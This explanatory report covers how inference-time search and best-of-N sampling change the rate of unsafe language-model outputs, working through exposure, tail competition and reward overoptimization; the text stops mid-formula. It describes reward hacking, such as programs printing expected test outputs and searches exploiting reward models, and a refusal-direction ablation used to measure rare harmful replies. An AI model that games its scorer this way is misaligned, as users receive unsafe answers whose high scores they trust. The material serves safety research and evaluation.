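# How Inference-Time Search Changes the Rate of Unsafe Outputs from Language Models

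## What is inference-time search, and what counts as an unsafe output?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and chooses each piece partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Inference-time search makes use of this variation. A developer runs a trained model many times on one prompt, or has it try several lines of reasoning, and a rule then picks the answer that the user sees. This takes more computation per question but does not change the model.

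Developers use inference-time search because it often makes answers more accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answer grade-school maths problems 40 times each and kept the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model using a search procedure roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on three maths datasets. But each additional attempt is also another chance to produce an unsafe answer, and whether the user sees that answer depends on the rule for choosing among the attempts.

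Inference-time search is one form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation per answer. Test-time scaling also includes letting a model reason for longer along a single chain, but search, as the term is used here, always involves comparing alternatives.

### Why two runs differ

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

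p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. At T = 1, it uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. The less likely token's probability drops to about 1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 25% at T = 2.

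A single early token can change the rest of the answer. The base policy is the distribution over whole answers that results from sampling tokens this way, before any search or selection.

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so every run should produce the same text. In practice, the text may vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because of rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the result.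 Once the company made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### How search turns many attempts into one answer

Suppose a parent asks a model how many millilitres of paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 20 kg, when the dose is 15 mg per kg and the syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. The child needs 20 × 15 = 300 mg, and the syrup contains 120 / 5 = 24 mg per ml, so one dose is 300 / 24 = 12.5 ml. If the model misreads the label as 5 mg per ml, it will answer 60 ml, nearly five times the right dose. If it divides 300 by 120 and forgets to multiply by 5 ml, it will answer 2.5 ml.

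Best-of-N sampling is the simplest kind of search. The system draws N complete answers, called candidates, independently from the base policy, and together they form the pool. A scorer, meaning anything that ranks candidates, gives each one a number, and the system returns the one with the highest. With N = 8, the parent gets whichever of the eight solutions scored best, even if the other seven disagree with it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard version to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to each maths problem and ranked them with a trained verifier. Niu and colleagues say extra candidates improve the final answer only if they are diverse enough and the selector is reliable, and this condition matters a great deal for safety.

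Self-consistency needs no scorer. Wang and colleagues prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled several chains of reasoning, and picked the most common final answer. If five chains out of eight end in 12.5 ml, two in 2.5 ml and one in 60 ml, the parent sees 12.5 ml. People usually call this majority voting, although the winner needs only the most votes, not more than half. The method works where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays rarely match word for word, so voting on open-ended text also needs a way to test whether two answers agree.

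Both of these methods wait until every candidate is complete. Tree search steps in earlier. It scores unfinished answers, extends the promising ones and drops the rest, and each partial line of reasoning is a branch. In beam search, as *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) implements it, the system:

1. samples N versions of the first step;
2. scores each of them;
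3. keeps the best N/M;
4. samples M continuations of each survivor, which brings the number of branches back to N, and returns to the scoring.

With N = 4 and M = 2, the system writes four first steps for the parent's question, keeps two and extends each of those twice. Suppose the model misreads the label as 5 mg per ml in one of the four new branches. If the scorer gives that branch a low score, the system drops it before it reaches the 60 ml answer. If the scorer rates it highly, the system keeps it, and half of the branches in the next round build on the misreading. The loop stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds. The system then adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, which combines scoring and voting. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as beam search with a depth of one.

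Monte Carlo tree search came out of computer Go, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the version for language models, which has no opponent. It repeats four phases. Selection walks down the existing tree to a promising branch. Expansion has the model write possible next steps from there. Simulation plays the branch forward, usually to a final answer, and scores the result. Backpropagation carries that score back up the path and updates the average of every step along it. During selection the system takes the step a with the largest value of

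Q(s,a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s,a) )

where Q is the step's average score so far, n(s) counts visits to the current point in the tree, n(s,a) counts the times that the search has taken this step, and c sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose that after ten visits one step has an average of 0.8 from eight tries and another has 0.6 from two. With c = 1 the totals are about 1.34 and 1.67, so the search goes back to the step with the lower average because it has tried it so little. When the budget runs out, the system typically returns the single path with the highest estimated reward, as in *SIGMA* (2025).

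Verifier-guided decoding is any generation method in which a scorer influences which tokens or steps are kept. Beam search becomes verifier-guided when it ranks candidates by a trained scorer instead of the model's own probabilities. Other designs combine the two by adding a weighted estimate of future success to the log-probability of the text so far. A baseline in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) keeps N partial solutions, called particles, steers them with a predictor of the eventual outcome, and applies a separate verifier only to complete particles. On the parent's question, such a predictor could steer the particles away from the misread label before any of them gives a dose.

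Dropping a branch early saves computation, but the search cannot return to it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that once a search has pruned every branch leading to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. The same must hold for safe answers. A low score from a trained scorer generally doesn't prove that a branch leads to nothing good, so pruning can discard good answers.

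### What the scorer measures

An outcome scorer rates a finished answer. A process scorer, usually a process reward model, rates the steps along the way, so a search can change direction before it reaches an answer. If the search is going to commit to an unfinished branch, the ideal score for that branch is the average quality of the answers that would follow from it. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* approximates this by running the model forward many times from each step and estimating from the results how likely that step is to lead to a correct answer. The researchers had first trained a scorer on a public dataset of human judgements on individual steps, but even plain best-of-N easily exploited it, probably because the judged solutions came from a different model.

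A program can check some answers exactly, by comparing 12.5 with a known result or by running a piece of code. For other answers, the system depends on a trained scorer, which may be a reward model that predicts what people would prefer, a verifier that predicts correctness, or a safety classifier that predicts harm. Search maximizes the scorer's output, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality or safety that this output is supposed to measure. For the parent, the true reward is a correct dose that an anxious reader cannot misunderstand, and the proxy is the reward model's score, which a confident tone or a tidy layout may also raise. Overoptimization is search so strong that the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

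Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far selection has moved a system from its base policy. It is the average, over the answers users see after search, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability after search and its probability under the base policy. It is zero when the two distributions match, and a larger value means that search has changed the distribution of answers more.

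### Three kinds of unsafe output

Harmful content is material that helps someone do damage or that is damaging in itself. A typical test request, from the StrongREJECT benchmark, asks for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. Writing that email is harmful even if the model does it well.

A dangerous error is a wrong answer to a legitimate question, where acting on the answer could hurt someone. The 60 ml dose is an example. A classifier that looks for malicious requests is unlikely to flag it, because nothing in the conversation is malicious. Fabricated facts are also dangerous errors when someone relies on them.

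Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting an error in the scorer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no information, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long, apparently because the process reward model scored both too highly. Reward hacking is called specification gaming when the flaw is in how someone specified the task. For example, a useless program can pass its tests by printing the expected results without computing them. These outputs count as unsafe because the high score is often the user's only reason to trust them.

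The kinds can overlap. If the scorer gave the 60 ml answer a top score because its working looked neat, that answer would be both a dangerous error and a reward hack.

### Three ways to count unsafe answers

The unsafe rate per sample, p, is the chance that one draw from the base policy is unsafe. Exposure is the chance that a pool contains at least one unsafe candidate. If the N draws are independent, all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^N, so

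exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The selected unsafe rate is the chance that the answer returned to the user is unsafe. It is the only one of these rates that describes what the user experiences.

Exposure can be high for models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Few services would draw 10,000 candidates for a single user, so these figures reflect the models' rare harmful replies more than the risk from any product. They also depend on the automatic judge that labelled the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one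 harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of entirely harmless pools as exposed. Olmo's low figure suggests that this judge makes such errors less often, at least on most of that model's replies.

Now take a prompt with p = 1% and N = 100. The chance that all 100 candidates are safe is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so exposure is about 63%. What the user gets depends entirely on the selector:

| Selector | Selected unsafe rate, N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
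|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always returns a safe answer if there is one | 1% | 10⁻³² | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| Always returns an unsafe answer if there is one | 1% | 15% | 63% |

A random pick doesn't depend on what the candidates contain, so the unsafe rate stays at 1% however many the system draws. A perfect safety selector fails only when every candidate is unsafe, which has probability p^N and practically never happens. A selector that ranks unsafe answers first returns one whenever the pool contains one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the same figure to show how a prompt can pass a safety test under greedy decoding and still carry a real risk under repeated sampling.

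The arithmetic assumes independent draws and one fixed p. Branches in a tree search share their early steps, so if one is unsafe, the others tend to be unsafe too. An average of 1% across many prompts may also come from a few prompts with much higher rates. If one prompt in a hundred always produced an unsafe answer and the rest never did, exposure would stay at 1% for any N.

With a real selector, the chance of returning an unsafe output falls somewhere between almost zero and 63%. It can be near the top of that range even if nobody designed the scorer to favour harm. If a reward model trained on helpfulness scores a full reply to a dangerous request higher than a refusal, best-of-N will return the full reply whenever the pool contains one.

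## How does choosing among more samples change the odds of an unsafe answer?

Each extra candidate raises the chance that at least one is unsafe, but best-of-N sampling returns an unsafe answer only if it outscores every safe one. The returned answer can therefore become less likely to be unsafe as N grows, and how large N can get before this stops depends on the scorer.

### How exposure grows with N

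In the 10,000-sample test by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five models, gave a harmful greedy answer to 16.6% of the 313 requests and at least one harmful reply to 99.5% after repeated sampling. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Phi-4 from 1.0% to 27.1%. Across the five models, the number of requests with a harmful reply rose by a factor of 6 to 60. Part of the increase may come from the change in decoding, since the repeated samples used a temperature of 1.0. More sampling also reversed the order of two models, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request and less safe after that.

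The judge was a small language model that the StrongREJECT benchmark team had trained to grade how much a reply would help a malicious user. It gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 and above as harmful. One Llama reply that scored 0.75 warned that forging a passport is illegal and then listed general steps for doing it.

A smaller test shows how much the choice of judge matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none of their three automatic evaluators found any successes. With 100 answers, a check for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 50%.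 One of the researchers read the answers and judged that about 42% of the requests had succeeded. Some of the replies that avoided the refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even the lowest figure is well above zero, although the researchers had not reworded any request to get around the model's training.

For a single prompt, the chance that all N candidates are safe shrinks exponentially as N grows, but the average of this chance over many prompts falls much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts. Prompts with a high unsafe rate per sample, p, produce an unsafe answer almost at once, so the prompts that have not yet produced one are increasingly those with tiny rates. If there are enough of these, with a density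 near p = 0 that behaves like p^(b−1), the share of prompts with no unsafe answer falls roughly as N^(−b). Llama 3 8B did not follow this pattern because every test prompt drew an unsafe answer from it within the sampling budget, so no group with tiny rates remained.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecast. They assume that unsafe rates across prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If a test with n samples per prompt gives an exposure of Eₙ, the forecast for a larger N is

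exposure at N ≈ 1 − (1 − Eₙ) (n/N)^α

where α describes how thinly the prompts are spread near zero. Suppose that half of all prompts are exposed after 100 samples and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 samples is 80%. If every prompt had the same unsafe rate, it would be 99.9%. In tests with deliberately adversarial prompts, forecasts from 100 samples missed the true figure at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average. Taking each prompt's observed rate at face value missed by 12 points, because a prompt with no harmful reply in 100 samples then counts as safe forever.

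Some published advice recommends far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least ten before a deployment decision. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of the failure rate settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Those sample sizes suit prompts on which a model alternates between refusing and complying. If the unsafe rate is one in 10,000, 50 samples will contain no unsafe reply 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then settle at zero.

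### Measuring rare failures without 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues got around the cost with importance sampling, an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. They built a version of the model that misbehaves often, sampled from that, and corrected for the difference. The estimate for one request is

(1/k) Σᵢ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] h(xᵢ)

where k is the number of samples, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of reply xᵢ under the original model and the unsafe version, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. With 500 ordinary samples there is only a 5% chance of seeing even one. Now suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each of them is 2,000 times as likely there as in the original. Its 500 samples contain about 100 harmful replies, each of which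 counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate comes out at 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000.

The correction works well only if the unsafe version would write the same harmful replies as the original. To build the unsafe version, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing and partly removed it. To bring the result closer to the original, they blended the two models' probabilities at each token and let the original model take over after the first part of the reply. They tried many settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one that seemed likely to give the steadiest estimates. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for fabricated facts, for example in answers about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. It requires access to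 the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

Because the estimates took little compute, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million. For a rewrite with the same meaning, it was 19%. In a pool of 16 candidates, the exposure would be 0.0015% for the original and 97% for the rewrite. This pair is extreme because it uses the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, so a measured exposure applies only to the exact wording tested.

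### From one prompt to a whole service

A developer also needs to know what will happen across millions of untested prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each test query would produce an undesired output and looked only at the queries with the highest chances. These chances grow with the number of queries n. If Q(n) is the chance that only one query in n exceeds, −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. Multiplying by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n gives a chance of 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

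The researchers fitted this line to the ten riskiest queries in each test set. They used tests of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of wording the same content. The importance-sampling estimates from Angell and colleagues don't rely on a single fixed text.

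Jones and colleagues assume one output per query. If a service draws N candidates each time, the chance that at least one candidate anywhere is unsafe becomes

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N

where pᵢ is the unsafe rate for query i. A service that draws 16 candidates for every query has the same exposure as one that answers every query 16 times. Its users still see only one of the 16 answers.

### Best-of-N as a contest between two best scores

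*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when the scorer picks an incorrect answer to a problem with a known solution. Here, "good" means correct or safe, "bad" means incorrect or unsafe, and p is the chance that one draw is bad.

A pool of N candidates contains about N(1 − p) good answers and Np bad ones. Best-of-N returns a bad answer exactly when the highest score among the bad answers exceeds the highest score among the good ones. A scorer can therefore rank good answers above bad ones nearly every time and still fail if it gives the highest scores to the few bad answers it misjudges.

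How high the top score gets depends on the shape of the distribution. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of m draws is roughly

μ + σ √(2 ln m)

The square root is about 2.1 for 10 draws, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million. As the number of draws increases, the mean's contribution to the top score stays the same while the spread's contribution keeps growing. The group with the higher mean therefore usually has the top score when there are few draws, but with enough draws the group with the wider spread usually does.

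Yano and colleagues prove a more general version with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They write the top score of each group as b + aZ, where b is its typical value, a is the size of its random variation and Z is a random variable with a standard distribution. Two quantities then settle the outcome:

α = a(good) / a(bad)

β = [ b(good) − b(bad) ] / a(bad)

In the ordinary case, α approaches a positive constant as N grows. There are then three regimes:

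- If β grows without limit, the chance of returning a good answer goes to 1.
- If β falls without limit, that chance goes to 0.
- If β approaches a constant, the chance settles somewhere in between, and more samples stop making a difference.

Similar conditions cover the cases where α goes to zero or infinity. If the scores follow bell curves, then as N grows, best-of-N almost always picks an answer from the group with the wider spread, or from the group with the higher mean if the spreads are equal. The in-between case requires both the spreads and the means to be equal. The scores then don't distinguish the groups, so best-of-N does no better than picking at random. The theorem also covers distributions with much heavier tails than a bell curve, and distributions with a maximum score.

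### Means decide early, spreads decide late

The limit says nothing about the first few samples. Let r be the chance that a random good answer outscores a random bad one. Going from one candidate to two changes the chance of returning a good answer by

p (1 − p) (2r − 1)

so the second sample helps if r is above one half and hurts if it is below. For bell curves, r is above one half exactly when good answers have the higher mean. Combining the early direction with the long-run winner gives four possible curves:

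| Higher mean | Wider spread | Chance of a good answer as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | Good answers | Rises towards 1 |
| Bad answers | Good answers | Falls, then recovers towards 1 |
| Good answers | Bad answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Bad answers | Bad answers | Falls towards 0 |

Yano and colleagues call the third case reward hacking. The danger is easy to miss because a developer who tests small values of N will see only improvement.

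To find where the trouble starts, they set the two typical top scores equal, μ(good) + σ(good) √(2 ln n) = μ(bad) + σ(bad) √(2 ln n), and solve for n:

n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 (spread gap)²) )

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7 samples. With a spread gap of 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the spread gap quadruples the exponent, so a small error in measuring the spreads can change n* by orders of magnitude.

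The formula gives a rough scale for when bad answers catch up, and Yano and colleagues warn that it is not the exact best N. In their simulations with bell curves it fell close to the best N. It can also be far off, as a direct calculation for the same two examples shows. The chance that best-of-N returns a bad answer is

N p ∫ f(s) [ (1 − p) G(s) + p B(s) ]^(N−1) ds

Here f(s) is the density of bad answers at score s, and G(s) and B(s) are the shares of good and bad answers that score below s. The integral adds up, over all scores s, the chance that one bad candidate scores s while the other N − 1 all score lower. The table uses p = 1%, a mean score 1 higher for good answers than for bad ones, and a spread of 1 for good answers.

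| Spread of bad answers | n* | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 1.0% | 0.54% | 0.69% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| 1.25 | 3,000 | 1.0% | 0.41% | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.51% | 0.75% |

The best number of samples in the first row is three or four, not far from the predicted 7. In the second row it is around 20, and the bad-answer rate starts rising slowly long before 3,000 samples. A developer who treated n* as a safe budget would draw too many samples.

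Exposure alone is a poor measure of the user's risk. At N = 100, 63% of pools contain a bad answer, but only 1.2% of users in the table's first row get one, because the scorer rejects the bad candidates in about 98 of every 100 pools that have any.

The formula for n* leaves out p, which matters when bad answers are rare. Yano and colleagues also give a version that counts each group separately, with N(1 − p) draws for good answers and Np for bad ones. In the first row of the table, this version moves the crossover from 7 samples to roughly 330,000. The bad-answer rate starts rising after a handful of samples but takes a great many more to become large, reaching 40% at a million.

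Even when good answers are more likely than bad ones to get very high scores, drawing more samples helps slowly. If an imperfect reward model picks the answer and its scores follow a bell curve, the chance of failure shrinks at best roughly as a power of N, the number of samples, rather than exponentially as it would with a perfect selector.

### What real reward-model scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested which of the four curves occur in practice, using a public collection of answers to maths and programming problems. The collection has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. They scored the answers with six reward models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. For each N, they drew N answers from the 10,000, picked the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

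Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of all cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the wider spread, a combination that leads to reward hacking if scores follow bell curves. The reverse combination, in which accuracy should fall first and recover later, occurred in 1.4% of cases.

The 71% probably overstates the danger. On grade-school maths problems, scores from one reward model, RAMO, had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49 for correct answers, against −4 and 1.4 for incorrect answers, which puts n* at about 22. But both distributions had a longer tail on the low side, and some of the extra spread among incorrect answers came from answers that scored too low to be selected. In a separate check on harder problems, 47% of RAMO's score distributions for correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for a bell curve,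 and 74% passed for a skewed version of the curve.

Reward hacking did occur, though. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the scorer, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192, but on the problems where hacking occurred, it fell from 16% to 5%. So average accuracy on a benchmark can improve steadily while accuracy on some prompts gets much worse.

### A rule for stopping early

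Nobody knows at run time which candidates are correct, so a system can't measure the two means and spreads directly. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone:

1. Draw at least 32 candidates and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers.
3. If the curve with the lower mean has the wider spread, calculate n* from the fitted values.
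4. Stop if n* is no larger than the number of candidates so far. Otherwise draw more and repeat, up to the planned budget.

The system then returns the highest-scoring candidate it has. With the Skywork scorer and a budget of 8,192, the rule raised accuracy on the hacking problems from 5% to 9%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged and saved 28% of the samples. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, it raised accuracy on the hacking problems from 6% to 12% and overall accuracy from 34% to 35%. These gains require no extra computation, but they recover only part of the loss, since 9% is still well below the 16% reached with the Skywork scorer and 32 samples.

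The rule can fail when incorrect answers have the higher mean, because it then mixes up the two groups. If correct answers also have the wider spread, it may stop just before accuracy would have recovered. Requiring a mean gap of at least 1 before stopping cuts the share of such cases from 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also cuts the share of cases in which the rule can help from 71% to 57%.

### From incorrect answers to unsafe ones

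The mathematics holds for any two groups of answers, so it applies to safe and unsafe answers too. It is not yet known whether their scores resemble those of correct and incorrect answers. Yano and colleagues tested only problems with checkable solutions and left open-ended tasks to future work.

The assumption that good answers score higher on average is the most likely to fail. Reward models usually prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one, but many are trained on what users like, and users often dislike refusals. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a judge that predicted user satisfaction as the training reward, and plain refusals and cautionary phrases lowered the reward in every environment. Best-of-N selection with such a scorer could raise the rate of unsafe answers from the second sample on. If unsafe answers scored one standard deviation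 higher on average than safe ones, with the same spread, an unsafe rate of 1% would rise to 1.5% at N = 2.

The shape of the upper tail also depends on the scorer's design. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. A best-of-N scorer built this way would give clearly unsafe answers no upper tail, but only if the safety score catches them. In a toy model in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), a rare class of missed unsafe answers rose from 2.3% of the selected answers at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192.

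A different problem is that the theory describes pools with many safe and many unsafe answers, but a safety-trained model produces few unsafe ones. With an unsafe rate of 1%, the first 32 candidates have a 72% chance of containing none. The early-stopping rule would still fit two bell curves to their scores, but the curves might separate long answers from short ones, or warm answers from curt ones, rather than safe ones from unsafe ones. And if unsafe answers had both a higher mean score and a wider spread, the rule would classify them as the good group and never stop the search, even though every extra sample does harm in that case.

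To use the theory for safety, a developer therefore needs labelled unsafe answers from the model in question, including some with very high scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also uses the upper tail to predict reward hacking in best-of-N. It presents its diagnostic as a check before deployment and requires independent verification against the ground truth.

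## Does best-of-N sampling overoptimize the reward model as N grows?

Researchers have known since 2021 that drawing too many candidates can make the selected answer worse. In the classic experiments, the decline is slow and starts only at large N. A bigger problem for safety is that particular kinds of bad answer can become more common even while true reward keeps rising on average.

### Early measurements, 2021 and 2022

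Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school maths. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. When they used best-of-N on new problems, accuracy rose until N reached about 400 and then began to fall. They suspected that larger pools of solutions included wrong ones that the verifier rated highly. They also found that a verifier much smaller than the solution-writing model still worked well, which suggested to them that verifiers often rely on rough cues.

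Measuring this effect properly is expensive because finding the true reward normally requires paying people to judge many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Best-of-N then selected the answers with the highest proxy scores. The researchers treated the gold model's score as the true reward, and because scoring an answer cost almost nothing, they could measure that reward at every N.

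The gain in true reward over a single sample followed a simple law:

R(d) = d (a − b d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and tested it at N = 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

They calculated the KL divergence from N alone:

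KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

An answer's rank u is the share of the base policy's answers that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of N draws has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(N u^(N−1)) over the best draw's rank. Because log u averages −1/N for the best draw, the KL divergence equals log N − (N−1)/N. This is about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 100 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

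In the law, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Because KL grows with the logarithm of N, that takes an enormous number of extra samples. If the peak is at N = 100, the law gives these values:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
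| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |
| 5 million | 14.4 | about 0% |

Drawing ten times too many samples reduces the gain by only 8%. Most of the gain comes early, so a developer who stops at 10 samples misses little of it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of selecting answers, describes it as common for performance to rise and then fall as N grows.

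### Why true reward falls

Gao and colleagues link a and b to two ways a proxy can go wrong, one of which is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise cannot make true reward fall. True reward can fall when the noise is larger for bad answers than for good ones, which is the tail competition that Yano and colleagues describe.

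The other problem is that strong selection finds answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may reward length without limit, and a large pool will contain some very long answers. Gao and colleagues think this problem explains most of the fall and therefore most of b. In their experiments, b shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

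The comparison covered only two sizes of base policy, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from selection, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

### The KL formula is an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that log N − (N − 1)/N can overstate the true KL divergence but never understates it. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time and the true KL divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

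The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model, log N − (N − 1)/N, fails when the same answers keep turning up in the pool. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. With N = 100 and δ equal to one in a million, that is 0.02 nats, so the formula works well for long answers that rarely repeat word for word. But if a model gives the same stock refusal on half of its runs and the scorer ranks it highest, best-of-100 will refuse practically every time, while the KL divergence will be about 0.69 nats instead of the 3.6 the formula gives. A small KL divergence can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour.

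### How much search a scorer can support

The reward models of 2022 were small by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how the best achievable true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

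σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

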